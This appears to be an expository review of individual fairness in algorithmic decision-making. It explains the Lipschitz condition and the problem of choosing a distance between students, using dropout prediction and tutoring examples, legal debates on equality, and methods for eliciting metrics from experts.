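# Similarity-based individual fairness and the choice of a distance between individuals, with education as the test case

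## What it means to treat similar people similarly

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for a given decision receive similar treatment. Researchers apply it mainly to prediction systems, which learn from past records and then score new people, such as loan applicants, patients or students. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) turned the requirement into a mathematical condition, and later work starts from that version.

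Group fairness, the more common approach, compares averages or error rates between groups instead of comparing individuals. Its simplest form, statistical parity, requires that each group receive a given decision at the same rate. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020) say that group measures are popular because it is hard to measure how similar two individuals are.

Suppose two students arrive at college with identical school grades, but one lives on campus while the other commutes and works thirty hours a week. A department deciding who may enrol in advanced calculus could reasonably treat them as alike. An adviser deciding whom to phone in October might not. Judging whether the college treated the pair fairly therefore requires stating how far apart they are for the decision in hand. A similarity metric is a function that takes two people and returns this distance,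 with a smaller distance meaning more alike. Zhao and Ng (2026) point out in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that nobody can apply the principle of treating similar people similarly before choosing whom to compare with whom, and how closely. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) adds that people have to define similarity from the context, because subtracting one person's attributes from another's is not enough to determine it.

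### Predicting who will drop out

Dropout prediction is the standard example in education. A college has too few advisers to contact every student, so it trains a model on the records of earlier students and uses it to estimate each current student's probability of dropping out. Advisers then contact the students whose estimated probability is above some cut-off.

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, built a model to predict dropout at a large public university in the United States. They counted students as dropouts if they did not return the following autumn. The model used 58 features, including school grades, admission test scores, choice of major and first-term course results. Its score was only a rough guess about any one student. Among residential students who entered in 2018, its predictions were right 83.9% of the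 time, barely better than the 83.1% from predicting that everyone stays, and it identified only 54% of those who left. It did better with online students, who drop out far more often. It was right for 76% of them and identified 67% of those who left.

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how such guesses affect advisers' lists at a public college in Ontario, which buys its system from a vendor and cannot inspect the model. They describe two composite students based on fieldwork and patterns in the college's data. The first is nineteen and managing well, but the system flags her, largely because of her postal code, her funding source and being the first in her family to go to college. The second is an international student struggling with coursework in his third language. Past international students completed their programmes at high rates, so the system rates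 him as safe, and no adviser hears of him until he fails to register for the next term.

### Why deleting protected attributes falls short

An obvious remedy, called fairness through unawareness, is to remove protected attributes from the model's inputs. These are characteristics, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Kizilcec and Lee class this remedy as a similarity-based rule, and it does use a crude idea of similarity. If two students differ only in sex, the model receives identical inputs for them and must give them the same score.

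Other features can carry the same information as a deleted one, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encoding. They argue that deleting the sex and romantic interest fields from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, and they cite an informal study that predicted men's orientation from that of their male friends. McConvey and colleagues name postal code, first language and funding source as features in student records that can stand in for deleted ones. The think tank Brookings notes in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that key measures commonly used as predictors are statistically associated with race.

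An older case shows how an apparently neutral criterion can lead to applicants being rejected for their origin. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes how St George's Hospital Medical School automated its first screening of applicants, using records of earlier human decisions. The screeners had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers of English. The system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and it kept doing so after non-native applicants' English had improved.

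How much the remaining data reveal about protected attributes varies. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o, a language model, school essays and asked it to infer each writer's gender and first-language background, with "uncertain" as a permitted answer. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about gender in roughly 86% to 96% of cases, depending on the essay topic, and about first-language background in 75% to 87%. Always answering "native" would have scored higher on language across the full set of essays, because more than nine in ten writers were native speakers on five of the six topics. College registry data can reveal much less. Yu and colleagues tried to predict four protected attributes from the other features in their dropout data, and only gender was plausibly recoverable.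 Removing all four also left the model's overall accuracy essentially unchanged.

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, measured how deleting the protected attribute changes a model's predictions. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one group's predictions would have to shift to match another's. Deletion cut the gap from 1.03 to 0.47 on records from American law schools, but barely changed the gap between girls and boys on mathematics grades from two Portuguese secondary schools (0.73 before, 0.74 after). Deletion therefore cannot guarantee similar predictions across groups. The remaining gap does not prove that the model has reconstructed gender, since the groups may also differ in the features that remain.

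Even without redundant encoding, unawareness would cover very few pairs of people, because it guarantees equal treatment only to those who match exactly on every remaining feature. It misses the pair in Kizilcec and Lee's example, two students of similar academic preparedness with predicted dropout probabilities of 70% and 30%. This difference could arise even if sex played no part in the predictions. Objecting to it requires a rule for people who are nearly alike.

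### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues' rule is a single inequality, which must hold for every pair of people:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two individuals and M is the decision procedure. M gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, so Mx is the set of probabilities for x and My is the set for y. D is the distance between those two sets, which measures how differently x and y are treated. On the right, d(x, y) is the distance between the two people for this decision. The difference in treatment may not exceed that distance. Mathematicians call this kind of bound a Lipschitz condition.

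The simplest way to measure D is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's chances of each outcome.

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P and Q are the two sets of chances, and the sum runs over every outcome a. Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as an offer or no offer. If one person's chance of an offer is p and the other's is q, their chances of no offer are 1 − p and 1 − q. Their chances differ by |p − q| for each outcome, so the treatment gap, which is half the sum of these differences, is also |p − q|. The gap always lies between 0 and 1.

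The distance d must be nonnegative, the same from x to y as from y to x, and zero from a person to themselves. Two different people may also be at distance zero. A metric in the strict mathematical sense must satisfy further conditions, but the inequality makes sense without them. Zhao and Ng, like many later researchers, multiply the distance by a constant c, which sets how much difference in treatment each unit of distance allows. Doubling c has the same effect as doubling every distance, so the choice of scale for the metric also affects how strict the rule is.

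### Three students and a tutor

Suppose a college sets each student's chance of being offered tutoring. It has a preparedness score for every student, and it defines the distance between two students as the difference between their scores, divided by 100. Ana scores 62, Ben 60 and Cara 30. The college gives Ana a chance of 0.30, Ben 0.70 and Cara 0.80.

| Pair | Treatment gap | Distance | Lipschitz condition |
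|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.40 | 0.02 | broken |
| Ana and Cara | 0.50 | 0.32 | broken |
| Ben and Cara | 0.10 | 0.30 | met |

Ana and Ben are almost equally prepared, yet Ben is more than twice as likely to get a tutor. Ana and Cara do differ, so the college may treat them differently, but by no more than 0.32.

The college could repair the schedule by raising Ana's chance to anything between 0.68 and 0.72, or by leaving Ana at 0.30 and cutting Ben to 0.32 and Cara to 0.62. Both repairs satisfy the condition, because it limits only the differences between students' chances. Dwork and colleagues note that identical treatment always satisfies it, so a college that offered nobody a tutor would comply. They let the decision-maker choose the compliant policy that best serves its own objectives, which is an optimisation problem that a linear program can solve.

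The condition also applies to students' chances of getting a tutor, not to who actually gets one. If Ana and Ben each had a chance of 0.70, one might get a tutor and the other not, and the college would still have met the condition. If the college instead gave a tutor to every student scoring below 61 and to nobody else, Ben's chance would be 1 and Ana's 0, a gap of 1 between students 0.02 apart. Under a distance like this one, any hard cut-off fails for the students just on either side of it, which is awkward because drawing up a list of students at risk is ordinary practice. Dwork and colleagues allow randomised decisions for the sake of fairness.

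Which policies pass depends on the distance, and the formal demands on d allow extreme choices. If the college sets the distance to 0 for every pair, no gap in treatment is allowed, so Ana, Ben and Cara must all have the same chance of a tutor, however different their needs. If it sets the distance to 1 for every pair of different students, every policy passes, because a treatment gap can never exceed 1. The college could then give Ben a tutor for certain and Ana none.

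A college could also excuse itself with a less extreme distance. If it divided the score differences by 5 instead of 100 and capped the result at 1, Ana and Ben would be 0.40 apart and the original schedule would pass in full, even though the students, their scores and their chances had not changed.

### Who supplies the distance

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling the justification of the metric's availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Their method enforces whatever distance it is given, even a wrong one. Ideally, they write, the metric expresses the ground truth about who is similar for the task. Where nobody has access to that truth, it may be the best approximation that society can agree on. They assume that the metric is public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expect that an outside body would typically supply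 it, such as a regulator that might impose one or a civil rights organisation that might propose one. This fits their distrust of the party making the decisions, which could otherwise adjust the distance until its policy passed, as the college does above when it divides by 5.

They also argue that institutions already use metrics without calling them that. Lenders rely on credit scores, and some colleges combine test scores with grades to compare applicants. They ask institutions to publish these metrics. They also caution that a single number such as a credit score is most naturally read as a measure of quality, a reading that is no longer clear once a distance draws on several attributes. The same caution applies to the preparedness score in the tutoring example.

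Where no metric exists, Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help build one, particularly for comparing two people from the same group. Comparing people across groups may take human insight and knowledge of the field. The inequality does not determine which features the metric should use, and there is disagreement over whether to include group membership. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) defines similarity through non-sensitive features only. Dwork and colleagues allow deliberate adjustment for group membership, and mention that some admissions offices add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups.

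Kizilcec and Lee accept that individual fairness depends heavily on the choice of metric, and that the metric may itself be unfair. They write that similarity-based fairness can still be feasible where domain experts agree on a valid distance. They suggest considering individual-level measures in education in particular, where "the availability of student data and frequent assessments" makes it easier to define "robust distance metrics", though they don't define "robust".

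The question is whether plentiful records and frequent assessment can give a college a distance between students that experts accept and that measures what it should. Kizilcec and Lee's illustration assumes that experts have determined that academic preparedness is the best single predictor of dropout, and that an accurate measure of preparedness already exists. With these hard parts settled, calculating the distance between Ana and Ben is simple arithmetic. More data could plausibly help a college measure preparedness, but it is less obvious that data can produce agreement among experts. A college could hold every quiz result for both students, and its advisers could still disagree about whether preparedness is the right basis for offering a tutor.

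## Deciding which differences between students may count

Before a college can calculate a distance between two students, it has to name the decision, then the construct, which is the quality the decision should depend on, and then the features that may enter the distance as evidence of that construct. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the last two choices. An admissions office might want to select on potential, and might count perseverance, or "grit", as part of it. The office cannot observe grit, so it uses a proxy such as a survey score. Student records can help the office find proxies, but choosing the construct is a policy decision.

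### One pair of students, three decisions

Suppose Ana and Ben have preparedness scores of 62 and 60, and Ana passed all her courses last term while Ben failed two. They are almost the same for a tutoring offer that depends on preparedness, but far apart for a decision about academic probation, which is a formal warning about poor results.

Admission is harder because colleges disagree about the construct itself. Friedler and colleagues describe three policies that an admissions office might reasonably adopt. The first is to admit applicants with high achievement at the time they apply. The second is to look for innate potential, regardless of how an applicant's upbringing has affected it. The third is to use admission as a social equaliser and compare applicants as they would have been with the same class background. Suppose Ana scored well above Ben on the admission test, but her school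 taught advanced courses and his did not. They are far apart under the first policy but may be close under the other two.

Makhlouf and colleagues give a similar example from hiring, with three applicants for two posts. The first has a bachelor's degree and the second a master's, and both have a year's experience. It is hard to say whether the first applicant is closer to the second or to the third, and by how much, especially if the company has not defined a metric for such cases. They conclude that individual fairness does not suit fields that lack a trustworthy distance.

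### What twenty hours of paid work should count for

Suppose now that Ben does 20 hours of paid work a week, while Ana and Cara do none. Some advisers think this should count, so the college adds a second term to its distance:

distance = score difference / 100 + w × hours difference / 40

The weight w sets how much paid work matters. Ana and Ben differ by 2 points and 20 hours of paid work, so the distance between them is 0.02 + 0.5w. Their chances of getting a tutor are still 0.30 and 0.70, a gap of 0.40.

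| Weight w | Distance between Ana and Ben | Gap of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | unfair |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | unfair |
| 0.76 | 0.40 | just allowed |
| 1 | 0.52 | allowed |

The verdict changes at w = 0.76. A college that picks this weight treats 20 hours of work as equivalent to 38 points of preparedness. The weight doesn't affect the distance between Ana and Cara, which stays at 0.32, since neither has a job. Their gap of 0.50 exceeds that distance, so the college would still have to change its schedule, though not because of Ben.

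The college cannot determine w from data alone. Suppose its records showed that students who work 20 hours drop out as often as students without jobs who score 38 points lower. Then w would be 0.76, but only if the college had already decided to measure distance by the risk of dropping out. An adviser could accept the finding and still set w to 0 because a tutor cannot give Ben more free time. Another adviser might want to know why Ben works. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should answer for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth or for bad luck. Even if a survey showed that Ben took the job to pay his rent, the college would still have to decide whether that reason should matter.

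The distance also has no direction. With w = 1, the college may give Ben a chance of 0.70 and Ana 0.30, or the other way round, because the gap is the same. If advisers count paid work so that working students will get more help, they also permit the college to give those students less.

### The charge that the principle is empty

Legal scholars debated this question long before anyone applied it to prediction systems. The idea of treating likes alike goes back to Aristotle. According to *Constitutional Law and Equality*, a chapter in a companion to legal philosophy, he cared more about this "proportional equality" than about any equality that all people share. In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), Peter Westen argued that the principle has no content until someone uses outside values to decide who is alike, and that it is superfluous once they have done so.

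In *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* (1982), Burton sets out the argument before attacking it. No two people are alike in every respect, so if "alike" means that, the principle of treating like people alike applies to nobody. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if that is enough, everyone must receive the same treatment. Both readings are absurd, so "alike" must mean alike under some moral standard for treating people. But a college that has such a standard can apply it to Ana and Ben separately, so comparing them adds nothing.

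Individual fairness clearly has the first half of this problem. Westen's two absurd readings match the two extreme distances in the tutoring example. One distance allows every policy, and the other requires identical treatment.

The second half fits less well, because Westen's standard prescribes a treatment for each person and a distance does not. Dwork and colleagues imagine two advertisers who use the same measure of similarity in creditworthiness, one to reach people with poor credit and the other to reach people with good credit. Both can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Since the distance leaves treatment open, the condition is still needed to rule out some policies. Peters, a later legal scholar, agrees that the traditional principle is a tautology but distinguishes it from a second principle that is not. Under the second principle, one person's treatment is itself a reason for treating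 another the same way. The Lipschitz condition resembles this principle, because Ben's chance of 0.70 limits how low the college may set Ana's.

Burton replies that rules are just as empty as equality. The American constitution protects "the freedom of speech", and he asks whether a state may make it a crime to hang its governor in effigy. The words do not determine the answer, so a judge has to assess likeness, by deciding whether the act is more like criticising the governor in a speech or more like conduct the constitution leaves unprotected. If emptiness were a good reason to give up equality, lawyers would have to give up rules as well.

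Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, argues more simply that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, and that people still need it because they have no other concept for recognizing that a difference in treatment matters. Westen (1983), in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals*, answered that equality is empty because of what the word means. Chemerinsky's reply seems enough for the college's case. The Lipschitz condition requires the college either to close the gap between Ana and Ben or to name a difference that justifies it. The college would still have to argue that paid work is a good enough difference.

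### Fleisher's objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) applies the emptiness objection to machine learning and adds three others. He argues against treating individual fairness as the definition of fairness or ranking it above other tests.

His version of the emptiness charge compares two universities. The first trains a model to pick students who will graduate with high grades and find jobs, using past admissions in which the committee favoured white applicants. The model learns to favour white applicants too, and this makes it accurate, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The second university wants a diverse student body and adds points to Black applicants' test scores, because the test may be biased and because they have usually had less access to test preparation. Its model learns to admit more Black applicants.

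Both models use race because it bears on the university's goals, and for each of them someone could define a distance under which the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Fleisher thinks the first case is plainly unfair and the second fair, or at least less unfair. The idea of similarity doesn't distinguish the two cases, so before choosing a metric, somebody has to judge when it is fair to take race into account.

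Borrowing a distance built for another purpose is also risky. Dwork and colleagues suggested starting from a cardiology system that helps doctors by finding earlier patients similar to the current one. Fleisher doubts that such a system contains the moral judgements that a fairness metric requires. The same doubt applies to a placement test that a college bought to sort students into mathematics courses and now wants to use to decide which students get tutors.

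A defender can reply that the metric is still useful for collecting people's moral judgements and applying them to every pair of individuals. Fleisher finds this promising, but says it concedes that the guidance comes from the judgements. That concession matters little to a college, which needs a way to check its advisers' lists and can do without a definition of fairness.

Fleisher also argues that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. He imagines an admissions system that rejects every applicant, and a criminal justice tool whose makers raise everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Neither treats similar people differently, but people in both cases could rightly complain. Similarly, if Ana, Ben and Cara have chances of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.62 of getting tutoring, those chances satisfy the original condition, and they still satisfy it if the college takes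 0.20 off each. Defenders of the condition could reply that such cases are unjust but not unfair. Fleisher answers that justice is fairness on John Rawls's influential view, and that nobody would correct a rejected applicant for using the word "unfair".

His most technical objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common measure exists for trading one off against the other. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee still cannot choose, which seems reasonable, but if the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points would have put Claire ahead.

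Fleisher turns this into a contradiction by adding an ideal applicant, Alice. Here d(A, B) is Bridget's distance from Alice, d(A, C) is Claire's before the retake, and d(A, C⁺) is Claire's after it. The committee is undecided both times, so he sets d(A, B) = d(A, C) and d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺). But Claire's application has improved, so d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C), which contradicts the two equalities.

The contradiction arises only if a college reads indecision as equal distance from the ideal, which it need not do. It could put Bridget and Claire close together, before and after the retake, because it does not want to treat them very differently. The Lipschitz condition does not require a ranking. The objection does apply to the weight w, however. Setting w = 0.76 means accepting that 20 hours of work is worth 38 points, and advisers may feel that no such exchange rate exists. Fleisher considers replacing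 the distance with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom. He notes that this would constrain treatment less, since a ranking does not record how large the differences are.

His remaining objection is that a distance learned from human judges may reproduce a bias they all share. He concludes that individual fairness is one tool among several. He treats a clear violation as evidence of unfairness and compliance as weaker evidence of fairness, and he would routinely combine the test with group measures.

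### Whether scores reflect merit or distort it

A college that has chosen preparedness as the difference that counts still sees only grades and test results. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the construct space, which contains the true features and the true distances between people, from the observed space, which contains the measured versions. They define a procedure as fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly, so the college must make an assumption about how the two spaces are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews.

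In the first, "what you see is what you get", measured distances are close to true ones. If d is the true distance between two people p and q, and d̂ the measured one, then for every pair

|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. Ana and Ben, who are 0.02 apart on paper, would then really be between 0.01 and 0.03 apart. A policy that treats students with similar scores similarly would also treat truly similar students similarly, give or take the error.

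The second worldview, "we're all equal", holds that different groups have almost the same distribution of the construct, so a difference in their scores comes mainly from the measurement. A college can also adopt this view as policy without believing it literally, and the mathematics is the same. For example, the college might accept that groups differ in achievement, attribute the difference to things outside students' control, such as the neighbourhood school, and decide to disregard it.

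Suppose two ethnic groups at the college average 60 and 50 on the preparedness score. Under the first worldview the 10-point difference is real, and under the second it is an artefact or something to ignore. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two worldviews contradict each other whenever observed results differ between groups. Both are extremes, and Friedler and colleagues allow for a case between them, in which a biased measure exaggerates a true difference. The college would then need to know how many of the 10 points are real.

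A school usually cannot tell from scores alone whether they are biased against a group of students. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) uses the example of reoffending. If police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, its recorded rate of reoffending will be too high. The true rate usually cannot be measured, so anyone judging a prediction of reoffending has to assume something about it.

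Frequent assessment can reduce only some measurement errors. More quizzes help average out random noise, which Friedler and colleagues treat as compatible with the first worldview because ordinary statistical methods can cope with it. But a test that understates one group's ability will keep doing so however often the college gives it.

Friedler and colleagues argue that individual fairness works only under the first worldview, because a policy that follows biased distances carries the bias into the decision. Under the second, they recommend group fairness. They place Dwork and colleagues' framework under the first worldview because its metric is the true distance, which nobody can know without assuming that scores are accurate or having some other account of how scores arise.

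Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), replies that the important disagreement is between the worldviews themselves, and that either one can guide the choice of a metric. Someone who thinks the scores are distorted can build a correction into the distance, as Dwork and colleagues had already described. They write that one philosophy behind affirmative action is that scores miss potential left undeveloped for lack of resources. A college that accepts this should treat the strongest students in a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest elsewhere, even where the original distance separates them. The natural way to do this is to change the distances between groups and leave those within each group largely unchanged.

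Adding a fixed number of points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores, which Dwork and colleagues mention as existing practice, has exactly this effect. In one of Fleisher's examples, a fair distance would treat a Black applicant with a score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Adding 150 points to every Black applicant's score would reduce the test-score distance between these two to zero and leave the distance between any two Black applicants unchanged. Binns's reply therefore seems right, and the warning from Friedler and colleagues applies to distances that nobody has corrected. But the size of the correction is a number like w that cannot be determined from the scores alone, and people with different worldviews will choose different values for it.

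### What members of the public would count

Since the choice is partly moral, a college might ask ordinary people which features should count. Two American experiments come close to doing this, although neither is about tutoring.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism*, studied software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. They took 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants who had very similar criminal histories but whom their model had rated differently, one low-risk and the other high-risk. The 234 participants who passed the attention checks all had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw either the criminal histories alone or the histories plus one other feature, and judged whether the difference in ratings was fair. The researchers reasoned that if seeing a feature made people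 more willing to accept the difference, a metric that included that feature would be worse at catching unfair treatment.

| Information shown | Judgements of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend a metric that counts age and sex and ignores race. Their argument for ignoring race is legal and moral. If two defendants match on everything except race and get opposite ratings, a metric that ignores race puts them at distance zero, so the ratings count as unfair, whereas a metric that includes race might put them far enough apart for the ratings to count as fair. In a separate question about the prediction model's inputs, rather than about who counts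 as similar, only 6.0% of participants thought the model should use race, compared with 17.5% for sex, 35.5% for age and 91.5% for criminal history.

The first row of the table may be the most important for anyone building a metric. The researchers chose these pairs because they were highly similar, yet participants accepted opposite ratings more than half the time, even before any demographic feature was introduced. The public's idea of a similar pair did not match the researchers', perhaps because participants saw one extra conviction as a large difference.

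In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) told 480 people about a fictional school district where a committee ranked eight students for scholarships, from $8,000 for the first down to $1,000 for the last. Participants saw each student's grade and group, which was Black or white in half of the conditions and "purple" or "yellow" in the others. They rated each ranking from 1 ("not fair at all") to 6 ("completely fair"). Some rankings followed the grades, while others moved students up or down to give the groups more equal shares. The 12 conditions, with 40 people in each, varied the group labels, the sizes of the two groups and whether grades ran from 90 to 100 or from 60 to 100.

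In every condition, people preferred rankings that followed the grades, and they liked a ranking less the further it departed from them. Race made some difference. One ranking by grade placed six students of one race above two of the other, and 92% of participants rated it positively when the six were Black, compared with 70% when they were white. In another scenario, where the ranking departed from grade order, 5% approved when it favored Black students and 18% when it favored white students. Participants also accepted reordering more readily when all the grades were close together. This fits the idea of a tolerance, the largest gap in treatment that people accept between students who count as similar.

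The experiment did not test an adjusted metric, although its result looks bad for such metrics. Participants saw a student with lower grades placed above a student with higher grades, with no explanation of the committee's reasons. In their written comments, some insisted on merit. Others were willing to consider family background or the difficulties that minority students face, but wanted to know how these had affected the order. Alkhathlan and colleagues suggest studying whether the scores themselves could better reflect a student's opportunities and potential. A college that added points to test scores would be doing something like this, since it would still rank applicants by score and could publish the adjustment rule.

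## Asking experts who is similar and turning their answers into a distance

Most advisers could compare two or three students, but few could say how much weight the distance should give to paid work. Researchers have devised ways to calculate a distance from such comparisons. The methods differ in the questions put to advisers, the number of answers needed and the assumptions made about the people answering.

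### What each kind of question reveals

The most direct approach is to ask an expert for the distance itself. Under the college's formula, Ana and Ben are 0.02 + 0.5w apart, so if an adviser puts them 0.27 apart, w must be 0.5. Such numbers are hard to give consistently. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, treats numerical questions as very demanding because most people are not used to making this kind of judgement. She adds that each answer may be harder to give than the last, since it has to fit with all the earlier ones.

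A same-or-different question asks only whether two people should count as similar. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) think experts can answer this far more easily than they can specify a distance. They describe a recruiter who knows that strong researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations than strong researchers in machine learning. She could readily say that two candidates are equally deserving, but would struggle to express this knowledge as a distance. Lahoti and colleagues therefore link each pair that experts judge equally deserving, and train a model to keep linked people close together. They need these judgments for only a sample of people.

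A same-or-different verdict is hard to interpret because it depends on where the expert draws the line. If "similar" means within 0.25, a "yes" for Ana and Ben implies that w is at most 0.46. If the adviser uses a looser standard, the same "yes" allows a larger w. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks separately which pairs are similar and how large a gap in their scores is acceptable. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) uses the verdicts directly as constraints, without a distance.

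An adviser can also rank two students, for instance by saying that Ben should get help before Ana. Advisers make this judgement all the time, but it doesn't show how far apart the two students are. Lahoti and colleagues use rankings to link similar people across groups. They have experts rank people within each group, then link people from different groups who hold the same relative position, such as the top tenth.

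In a triplet question, an expert judges whether one person is more like a second person or a third. Experts don't have to give numbers or agree on how alike two people must be to count as similar.

| Question | Answer | What it implies about w |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are Ana and Ben, from 0 to 1? | 0.27 | exactly 0.5 |
| Are Ana and Ben similar? | yes | at most 0.46, if "similar" means within 0.25 |
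| Who should get help first, Ana or Ben? | Ben | nothing |
| Is Ana more like Ben or Cara? | Ben | below 0.6 |

The last row comes from comparing two distances. Ana is 0.02 + 0.5w from Ben and 0.32 from Cara, so an adviser who answers "Ben" believes that

0.02 + 0.5w < 0.32

which gives w < 0.6. This is enough to settle the dispute over the tutoring schedule. The gap of 0.40 between Ana's and Ben's chances is acceptable only if w is at least 0.76, so an adviser who finds Ana more like Ben than Cara is committed to calling it unfair. The answer "Cara" would mean only that w is above 0.6, which leaves the matter open.

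Some triplets give no information about w. Suppose an adviser is asked, "Is Ben more like Ana or Cara?" Ben's distance is 0.02 + 0.5w from Ana and 0.30 + 0.5w from Cara. He works 20 hours more than either of them, so paid work adds the same amount to both distances and the answer is "Ana" whatever w is. The answer to "Is Cara more like Ana or Ben?" does depend on w, because Cara's distance is 0.32 from Ana and 0.30 + 0.5w from Ben. If the adviser answers "Ana", w must be above 0.04.

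Now that the college knows w is between 0.04 and 0.6, it can choose its next question to cut that range in half. The question requires a student without a job who scores about 45, which is 17 points below Ana. If an adviser judges Ana to be more like Ben than like this student, w is below 0.3. Otherwise, it is above 0.3. A college with more student records is more likely to find a student with the right score.

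An adviser's answers to triplet questions cannot determine the overall scale of the distance, no matter how many there are, because doubling every distance would loosen the Lipschitz condition without changing any answer. In the example, the college had already fixed the scale by dividing score differences by 100.

### How many answers a college would need

Dwork and colleagues left this as an open question. They imagine an unknown right metric d* and a costly panel of experts who can state d*(x, y) for any pair. They ask how many pairs the panel must judge before someone can calculate a metric d that is never wrong by more than a factor C:

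1/C ≤ d(x, y) / d*(x, y) ≤ C for every pair

Even C = 2 is loose for the college. The true distance between Ana and Cara is 0.32, so the calculated distance could be anything from 0.16 to 0.64. Their treatment gap of 0.50 breaks the condition under the true distance but would satisfy it if the calculated distance were 0.64.

Judging every pair of 100 students would take 4,950 judgements, but the panel can skip some pairs if the distance is a metric in the strict sense. Such a metric satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one person to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If the panel puts Ana and Ben 0.02 apart and Ben and Cara 0.30 apart, Ana and Cara must be between 0.28 and 0.32 apart, so the panel doesn't need to judge that pair. Dwork and colleagues note that computer scientists already study small summaries from which every distance in a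 metric can be approximately recovered. They suggest that a college might need fewer questions if it accepted that some fraction of the distances would be badly wrong.

### Ilvento's method: many comparisons and few numbers

Ilvento relies mostly on triplets and asks for numbers only when necessary. She observes that a college can safely underestimate distances, because any treatment gap that fits within an underestimate also fits within the true distance. She defines a submetric as a distance that never exceeds the true one by more than a small error α. Setting every distance to zero would meet this definition but be useless, so she also checks how many pairs keep a reasonable share of their true distance.

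The method begins with one student as a reference point, whom Ilvento calls a representative. Suppose the college picks Ana. It then takes these steps:

1. Advisers answer questions of the form "Is Ana more like this student or that one?", and a sorting program uses their answers to line up the other students from nearest to farthest.
2. An adviser gives a number for Ana's distance from the first student in the line and another for her distance from the last.
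3. If the two numbers differ by more than α, the college splits the line in half and repeats step 2 for each half. Otherwise it gives everyone in that stretch the first student's number.
4. The college calculates the distance between any two students as the difference between their distances from Ana.

In symbols, with r for the representative and D for the true distance, the last step is

Dᵣ(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

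By the triangle inequality, this is never more than the true distance between x and y. Sorting N students takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 1,000 students, that is about 10,000 comparisons, while the number of pairs is 499,500. The number of numerical answers needed grows only with 1/α or log N, whichever is larger, so doubling the number of students adds very few.

Using one representative can badly distort the distances. With w = 0.5, Ana is 0.27 from Ben and 0.32 from Cara. If Ana is the representative, the calculated distance between Ben and Cara is 0.05. Their true distance is 0.55, because Ben differs from Ana in paid work and Cara differs from her in preparedness. The result also puts Ben closer to Cara than to Ana, which every adviser using this distance would reject. Ilvento acknowledges that her submetrics can reverse comparisons on which all the judges agree.

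Ilvento addresses this by repeating the procedure with several representatives and keeping the largest distance found for each pair, which is still never too large. The error for a pair is at most twice the distance from the representative to the nearer of the two people, so the method works best when everyone has a representative close by. Ilvento shows that choosing representatives at random works if enough people have many others near them. Suppose a good share of students each have at least 4% of the student body close by, and the college accepts a 5% risk that the random selection fails. By her formula, the college then needs 156 representatives. At 10,000 comparisons each, that is more than 1.5 million questions for 1,000 students, far more than the number of pairs. She describes her guarantees as conservative and suggests that choosing each new representative based on the earlier ones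 may be more efficient.

To avoid questioning advisers again about every new student, Ilvento would train simple classifiers on the existing answers. These would predict from a student's record whether the student is within, say, 0.1 or 0.2 of each representative. This works only if the record contains the information the advisers relied on. She gives the example of an applicant who took a year away from school, which means something different if the reason was illness rather than a suspension. If advisers agree but the classifiers cannot reproduce their judgements, she takes this as a sign that the decision may need a human.

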